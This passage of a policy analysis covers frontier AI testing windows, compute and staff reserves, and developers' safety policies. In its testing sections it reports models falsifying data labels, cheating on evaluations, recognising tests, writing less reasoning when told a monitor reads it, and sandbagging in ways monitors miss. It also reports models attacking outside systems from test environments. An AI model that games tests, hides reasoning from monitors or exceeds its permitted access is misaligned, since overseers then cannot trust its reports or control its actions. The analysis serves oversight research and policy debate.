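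RAND, an American research organisation, has run more exercises than this, but they are less directly relevant to racing. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. He describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that participants discuss what an acute crisis involving advanced AI means for American security, guided by a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. In the scenario "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times, they play senior officials who must advise the president on how to respond. All the players advise the same government, so nobody has to choose between safety and beating the others.

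### Where people depart from the models

As the formal models predict, people in the online race often chose a danger that both players would have been better off avoiding. They also tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe, which resembles the strategies in Han's earlier work and the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. There is weaker support for Armstrong's model, in which the leader spends its advantage on safety, because players with a lead were more cautious only if they had just played Safe.

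The participants differed most clearly from the evolutionary model in how they responded to danger. The model predicts that Unsafe play should almost vanish as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people barely reacted to the increase. At 10%, where the model predicts almost no caution, they still chose Safe more than a third of the time. In Gan's model, labs adjust their speed closely to the hazard that a month of delay would remove. If managers are more like the people in this experiment, better estimates of the danger will do less to protect a reserve than Gan's model implies, and evidence that a rival is also holding back will do more.

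People also differed far more than the theory allows. At every level of risk, some almost never chose Unsafe and others almost always did. With so few frontier developers, the outcome could depend heavily on who runs them. Players also tended to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe, so one reckless developer could lead others to use up their reserves as well as its own.

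## What additional testing time finds

Unlike players in the online race, frontier developers can take extra time to find out how dangerous their technology is. The value of that time depends on what their testers would find. Running more of the same tests will reveal some faults but not others, however long the tests continue.

### Rare faults and long tasks

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the independent evaluator Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

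With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had a 16% chance of seeing Astra falsify anything. With 1,000 runs the chance would have been 82%, and with 10,000 it was a near certainty. Further testing adds much less. Allowing for chance, 17 cases in 10,000 runs are consistent with a true rate of 0.10% to 0.27%. Another week at the same pace would have narrowed the range to roughly 0.13% to 0.22%, which would hardly affect a decision about release.

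Repeating a test also affects how capable a model looks. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking exercises. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but it solved nine of the ten exercises at least once. Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and solved six exercises at least once. An attacker can keep trying, so a developer that runs each exercise only once will underestimate the danger.

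A single attempt can take more than a day. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser through flaws that nobody had found, and gave it no hints. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat those. Astra would have failed a one-day test. More chips might not have made it much faster, since it could already divide the work among as many as 64 subagents.

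### Problems that time can solve

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. OpenAI uses 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge as one sign of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The warning level is 80%. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the score is 90%.

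The true figure is somewhere between, and testers can look for it with a version of the model that has no refusal training. OpenAI did this for several harder biology tests. The two versions scored 0.42 and 0.45 on one test, and 0.40 and 0.35 on another, so refusals made little difference to those scores. Elicitation can also fail in less obvious ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test of whether that model could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Anthropic had limited confidence in the result because the model was so under-elicited, but had no other test to use.

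Evaluators also run out of staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity can delay measurements until after a release or lead METR to skip a model entirely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did not manage to test how well monitors could catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. AISI also could not properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its external red-teaming had confirmed that this version blocked the serious attacks already found, but AISI could not verify that. A few more weeks or more staff would probably have filled these gaps.

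Laboratory studies of how much a model helps people take even longer. OpenAI said such studies might still change its view of Astra's biological abilities, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution without waiting for the results. This approach works whenever the slow study could only show that the safeguards were unnecessary. A developer that releases a model first and plans to add safeguards if the study shows they are needed has no such protection in the meantime.

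### Tests that have stopped working

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tried, so more time on this test would reveal nothing. The score may also be inflated, because in one task Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have also saturated, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

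Cheating can spoil a test in a different way. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The result depends on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
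|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Another week of runs would have narrowed the intervals, but METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on to determine which row to believe.

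### Astra and the tests it recognised

Apollo had difficulty testing Astra mainly because the model often recognised that it was in a test. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned this in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. The true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol (Transformer, 2026). Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

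Rodriguez (2026) went further in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, saying that OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they could not judge the model's safety. That accurately describes Apollo's conclusion about deception, but other evaluators got clear answers to narrower questions. Irregular, for example, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, and that it never broke into a fully hardened target.

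If Astra falsifies labels only when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects half its tests at random, its real rate would be 0.34% instead of the measured 0.17%, which is still low. The bigger worry is that recognition isn't random. Tests of the most serious misbehaviour tend to offer the model an unusually tempting opportunity, which may make them look staged. A model that recognised all of those tests could pass a million of them without anyone learning how it behaves in real work.

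OpenAI has some evidence against this. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being in a test, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol. Building tests from real work therefore seems to reduce the problem, and Astra's stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain its better behaviour.

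Monitors may miss awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less of it, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. OpenAI also instructed Astra and Sol to sandbag (deliberately do badly) on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly every sandbagged answer from Sol but fewer than 11% of those from Astra.

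These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not that it would do it unprompted. However, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing the same thing covertly.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this can cast doubt on its bad results as well as its good ones. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the whole setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had worked this out, the 60 attacks are weak evidence of what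 it would do in a real setting.

AISI is running follow-up experiments on this. More time should help, because researchers can vary how realistic the setting looks and see whether the behaviour changes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an older set of tests in which the model being tested works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Astra in those tests.

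METR had anticipated some of this in June, when it tested Sol. It found Sol's open cheating fairly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch that, it could probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that visibly misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra fits that description, but OpenAI may also have trained it better. METR thinks evaluators cannot distinguish between these explanations through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

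### What METR could judge from Anthropic's evidence

In October 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low". It listed, as one limit of its analysis, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public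 version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance is fragile. If the risk is low because the models are weak, an unexpected capability gain would remove most of the reassurance, and the same evidence would be far too thin to justify a release. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

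METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk of AI research becoming automated. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. For a companion study, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks.

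That estimate describes a trend across many models, so no test of a single model could have produced it. The work also didn't have to fit into the days before a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a similar approach, assessing the agents in use inside four developers over four weeks. Reviews like these can continue while models ship, so they take little time away from pre-release testing, but their findings may come too late to stop a particular release.

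### What automation saves and what it misses

Automated testing can cut weeks of work to hours if the developer has enough chips. Part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100, an older AI chip. Ten thousand such chips would finish that in about 20 hours. The wider search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI deployed fixes.

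Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They had less access than OpenAI's internal testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the secret safeguard policies, so the result doesn't prove that machines are better at finding jailbreaks. To judge when to stop, a developer would also need to know how long the search ran before each discovery, which the total of 200,000 hours leaves out. If the last three failures took 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find, another day of searching is unlikely to find a fourth, but if they took 1,000 hours each, the developer should keep searching.

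Automated searches can also miss relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for test sessions in which Claude might have reached the internet by mistake. The agents found about 141,000 transcripts, and a scan of these revealed three break-ins into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

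Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, the review would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so it had to be automated. But an unrelated task exposed the gap in the first search, and running that search for longer would not have closed it.

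Faults in safeguards can last even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Errors in the tests themselves are also common. One of OpenAI's biology tests was meant to hide how many of the five options were correct, but the name of a software setting revealed the number. OpenAI learned this from the models' transcripts. It also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

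Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts. Anthropic also recommends testing with long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

### Calendar time or more compute

More compute can substitute for more time when a test consists of many short, independent runs. A test needs a minimum period when one step can't start until the previous one finishes, or when its speed depends on people or living cells.

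| Work | Effect of more compute | What sets the minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Short automated tests and jailbreak searches | Shortens them almost in proportion | Expert checks of the results |
| Long tasks done without human help | Allows more attempts at once | The longest single attempt, such as 41 hours for the browser attack |
| Expert red-teaming | Little, though more testers help | Time for testers to learn the safeguards and adapt |
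| Trials of help with laboratory work | None | The experiments and the people doing them |
| Tests built from new flaws or new data | None | Waiting for the flaws or data to appear |
| Repair and retesting | Speeds up the retesting | Finding the cause and making the fix |

Some of this work can be done before training ends. One of OpenAI's biology tests is based on a 30-day experiment in which viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together. Researchers had already run the experiment, so OpenAI only had to ask Astra to predict the results. A developer can also recruit volunteers for laboratory trials and agree access terms with outside evaluators months ahead.

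Testers have to wait for the model during long attempts and repairs, and they may have to start again each time it changes. If OpenAI had trained Astra further after the browser attack and repeated the test at the same speed, the two rounds would have taken 82 hours, longer than the three days Apollo had for all its testing.

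## How much time, compute and staff developers have set aside

Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra are part of an incomplete public record. Developers publish their models' scores in detail but reveal much less about how long testers had, or how many staff and chips were available to handle unexpected results. Outsiders have pieced together the rest from evaluators' reports and employees who spoke to journalists.

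### From six months to a few days

In an April 2025 Financial Times report, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month.

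One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 after a week of testing, testers working at the same pace would have found these capabilities more than seven weeks after its release.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

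The contrast between six months and a few days is somewhat unfair. OpenAI described its six months with GPT-4 as time spent making the model safer, so that period included repairs and further training as well as tests. The eight people were also anonymous, and each may have seen only part of the work. But OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient, more or less conceding that testing had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

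Fitting six months of testing into one week would mean working 26 times as fast. Automated question sets can easily be run that fast, but laboratory trials and expert red-teaming can't. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, one tester argued that OpenAI was wrong to cut testing because stronger models called for more caution.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had left out some tests. The company had committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning models, which means training a copy further on a dangerous subject to see how capable it could become, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for example, described a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no fine-tuning results for newer models. This omission matters more than the number of days set aside for testing, because extra time would not have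 helped if the tests were never planned.

### Testing windows and release dates

The available figures cover different kinds of work:

| Model | Release | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 6 months | Internal use, testing and safety work |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 1 week | OpenAI's safety tests |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Evaluations by staff and outside testers |
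| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | Testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 6 weeks | Wide internal use before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 days | Apollo's tests of a near-final version |

OpenAI had much longer with Astra than Apollo did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that internal tests of Astra returned strong results on 7 August, at least 25 days before the release. Apollo's window was therefore at most an eighth of the time that OpenAI had known Astra was unusually capable. Those early tests may have used a less finished version, but OpenAI could still have given Apollo access to it.

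Some outside reviews finish only after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the report and published its conclusions on 12 March, too late to affect the release.

Developers hurry partly because their competitors release better models so quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that took a person four minutes, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that took 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months on average. If progress continued at that rate while a developer spent six months testing a model, its competitors would release models that could handle tasks more than twice as long. Opus 4.6 doubled the record of GPT-5.2, which was two months old.

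OpenAI released o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 about four months apart, with smaller updates in between. Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 came closer together. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days later. Close releases don't prove that a company is skipping tests, since minor updates need fewer.

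Evaluators inside a company also have to test models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. If each needed six weeks of internal use, as Mythos Preview had, the next model would arrive before or at about the end of that period, and a single team would have almost no time for repairs between models.

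These windows don't show how much slack the developer had, since a company with a three-day window could have a month of slack if it was willing to move the launch, while one with a six-week window could have none. To measure slack, outsiders would need to know the last date on which the company could have postponed the launch without breaking a promise to customers, which developers don't usually publish.

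### Compute for safety

OpenAI made the most famous promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the promise didn't include compute secured later, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds more. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 compute is only 2.5% of its total three years later.

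The team did not last long enough for this to become a problem. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike had disagreed with the company's leadership over safety and thought that products were taking priority, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A promise of compute does little to help a team that must still request each allocation and compete with product teams for it.

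In September 2026 OpenAI said it had moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety. That is a smaller percentage than the 20% it promised in 2023, but if compute doubled every year, it would be two to four times as many chips as that promise covered. It is also a large change by the standards of Gan's model, where raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% removes a good part of the risk. The comparison holds only if the 5% to 10% was added to what safety teams already had and refers to all of OpenAI's compute. If it refers only to research compute, the share of the total is smaller.

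Little of this compute is probably idle, because researchers can fill any number of chips with experiments. It may still be easier to use in an emergency than the chips that serve customers, because a developer can stop an alignment experiment for a weekend and run urgent tests without customers noticing. This delays the experiment, so the company can do it once or twice but not every week.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to some of OpenAI's computing costs, and this extra compute isn't spare either. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for it. That gives the company a reason to keep the monitored share of its work small.

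Putting training on hold can free much more compute than any of these measures. While its largest planned run was on hold in August, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. The company had not reserved chips for this work in advance, but it could postpone the run that would have used them. When a problem is unexpected, that option may be as useful as reserved compute.

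### Staff moved from capability work

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as chips in autumn 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and inference. In late November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next training run and said it was moving more than 100 other employees, including some senior technical leaders.

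These transfers increase safety work and take people away from making models stronger, so they should shift the balance between the two more than hiring the same number of new safety researchers would. They may also be quicker, because an engineer who helped build the reinforcement learning system already knows where a model could cheat in it.

But the figures cover only transfers, and it is hard to judge the size of the effort without knowing how many people already worked on safety. Adding 100 people would be a big change if Anthropic had 200 before, but a modest one if it had 1,000. The new arrivals also have a lot of work to do. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was moving research to more restricted computing clusters and replacing outside software with its own.

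The transfers do show that the company could move more than 100 skilled people from its capability teams when it decided to, so in that sense those teams were its reserve. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, notes that Dario Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The same people could therefore return to capability work if a rival pulled ahead, which is when players in the online race experiment also tended to give up on safety.

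### Anthropic's doubled pace

How useful these reserves are depends on how fast the models are changing. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It compares recent progress on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and includes models that the company had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

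The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated that as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

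METR said the true figure might be lower because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The figure could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

The acceleration was hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. He also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer that planned its testing around the top of that range would have faced about 50% more progress than it had prepared for.

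If the amount of testing a company needs depends on how much its models improve, and its testers have not become faster, then an evaluation team that was busy 45% of the time would be busy 90% of the time once the pace of improvement doubled. With three-week tests and the same assumptions as before, Kingman's formula puts the average wait at 2.5 weeks in the first case and 27 weeks in the second. If AI also made the testers twice as fast, the team would still be busy only 45% of the time. That speedup seems possible for automated tests, which are themselves well-specified tasks, but much less likely for judging whether a model is hiding something.

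Faster development also increases the progress a developer gives up by waiting. At twice the speed, a six-week wait gives up as much progress as the developer used to make in 12 weeks. Its lead also shrinks if rivals speed up equally, because they can close in two months a gap that used to take them four. It is unclear whether rivals have sped up equally, since METR's estimate covers only Anthropic.

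### What employees have said

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 1,200 had signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", by the time Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that intense competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone.

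This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the formal models describe. It is weaker evidence of conflict between staff and management, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. It also does not show how much time or compute any safety team had.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September 2026 after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post reproduced in am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, agreed that people there really believed AI could kill everyone. A day later, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also criticised the pace of development and asked for more openness, according to Exame's *Sam Altman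 diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

In his work, Coxon saw up close how fast the companies were building models, but he probably saw less of how they tested them. His resignation is therefore better evidence of their speed than of how much time they allowed for testing.

The companies did not reject the criticism outright. Exame reports that Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers, although he had dismissed a public call for a pause in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed, but he accepted that this was no longer enough. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often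 given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

Employees can sometimes change a decision without leaving. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Warnings that worked quietly would rarely reach the press, so public testimony probably overrepresents cases in which employees felt ignored.

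### Figures that remain private

Even employees may not know how much their company has set aside. In 2025 a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, an AI newsletter, that safety procedures were so compartmentalised it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

Government testing has not made the record much clearer. OpenAI submitted Astra to a voluntary US review that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. CBS News reported in September that the framework for these reviews was confidential, and that neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or even confirm that a review had taken place. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 30 days the government used.

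METR had far better access at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for details of training methods, but much less so for the number of evaluators, the planned and actual length of each test, or the share of safety compute that the company could free within a day. Those figures would show how much slack it has.

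Outside evaluators may soon be able to learn some details of the time, compute and staff that developers have set aside. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations to study its models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people there for four months, about two person-years of work, compared with its three days on Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo that the testing team has no time to spare, Apollo must get formal confirmation from OpenAI or establish this independently before publishing it.

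## Reserves required by company policies and governments

An evaluator inside a company can report that the testing team has no spare time but cannot make the company provide any, whereas written rules could. Developers have adopted their own policies since 2023, and governments have since added requirements. Most of these rules specify what developers should test, disclose or report, and very few require them to wait.

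### Alarms set below the danger level

Most frontier developers have published a safety policy that describes when they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had a schedule for evaluations, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute is the processing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A developer that uses twice as many chips twice as efficiently has four times as much. The three-month limit was meant to cover improvements that need little new training, such as better tools and prompts. Google DeepMind's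 first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

A model can become dangerous between two tests, so both companies planned to set a warning level below the dangerous one. DeepMind calls the dangerous level a critical capability level and the warning level an alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical capability level before the next tests. The gap between the two has to cover all the growth in capability between tests, plus any growth while the developer builds safeguards.

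Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer tests after every fourfold increase, and safeguards take three months to build. A model that falls just short of triggering the alarm at one test can have four times the effective compute at the next. While the safeguards are being built, effective compute grows by another factor of 1.8. The alarm therefore has to go off at about a seventh of the effective compute at which danger begins. If progress is twice as fast, so that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, it grows by a factor of 3.2 in those three months, and the alarm has to go off at about a thirteenth.

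Doubling the pace of progress also halves the time evaluators have to finish each round of tests, because a fourfold increase in effective compute takes 3.6 months instead of 7.2. Testing every six months instead would avoid this time pressure, but effective compute would grow tenfold between tests rather than threefold. A model could then go from below the alarm to beyond the danger level without being tested in between. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in 2026, so a buffer that was wide enough in 2024 may not be now.

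Both companies have since made their schedules more flexible. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, and disclosed that it had once finished a set of evaluations three days late. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, kept the alert thresholds but no longer tied tests to a fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models and were to appear every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, retains the reports and provisions for outside reviewers.

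In each case, the developer chose the interval and could lengthen it. Outsiders can see whether a report came out on time but usually can't tell whether an internal test happened on schedule.

### Clauses that loosen under competition

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements for a type of dangerous capability if a rival releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

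The reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's model any less dangerous.

The condition that OpenAI stay more careful than its rival should keep developers from repeatedly lowering their safety standards in response to each other. If OpenAI drops to just above a careless rival's level, a rival with the same clause has no grounds to drop further. But the least careful developer would still set the level for everyone else. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to lower its standards, with advice from an internal safety group, and outsiders would have to rely largely on what the company chose to share.

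Other developers also said their safeguards might depend on what competitors do. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. DeepMind notes in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

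Anthropic went further in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It also turned some demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND's Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights against very capable hackers. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

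Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company also argues that falling behind would be bad for safety because a less careful developer would then lead.

By Gan's figures, Kaplan's first claim is too strong. If one of three labs held back alone, it would still achieve about 27% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would. But that lab would give up almost any chance of leading, so Kaplan is right about what it would lose.

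Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader uses its lead to improve safety. But Anthropic makes both judgements itself, and a company that is a few weeks ahead could plausibly deny that it is leading.

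Developers can also loosen a rule without citing a competitor. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3, a stricter security standard, had to cover. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The change may have been sensible, since protecting model weights against skilled employees is very hard. But when a company can rewrite a requirement just before it applies, the requirement sets a target and does not guarantee a reserve.

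### European and state laws

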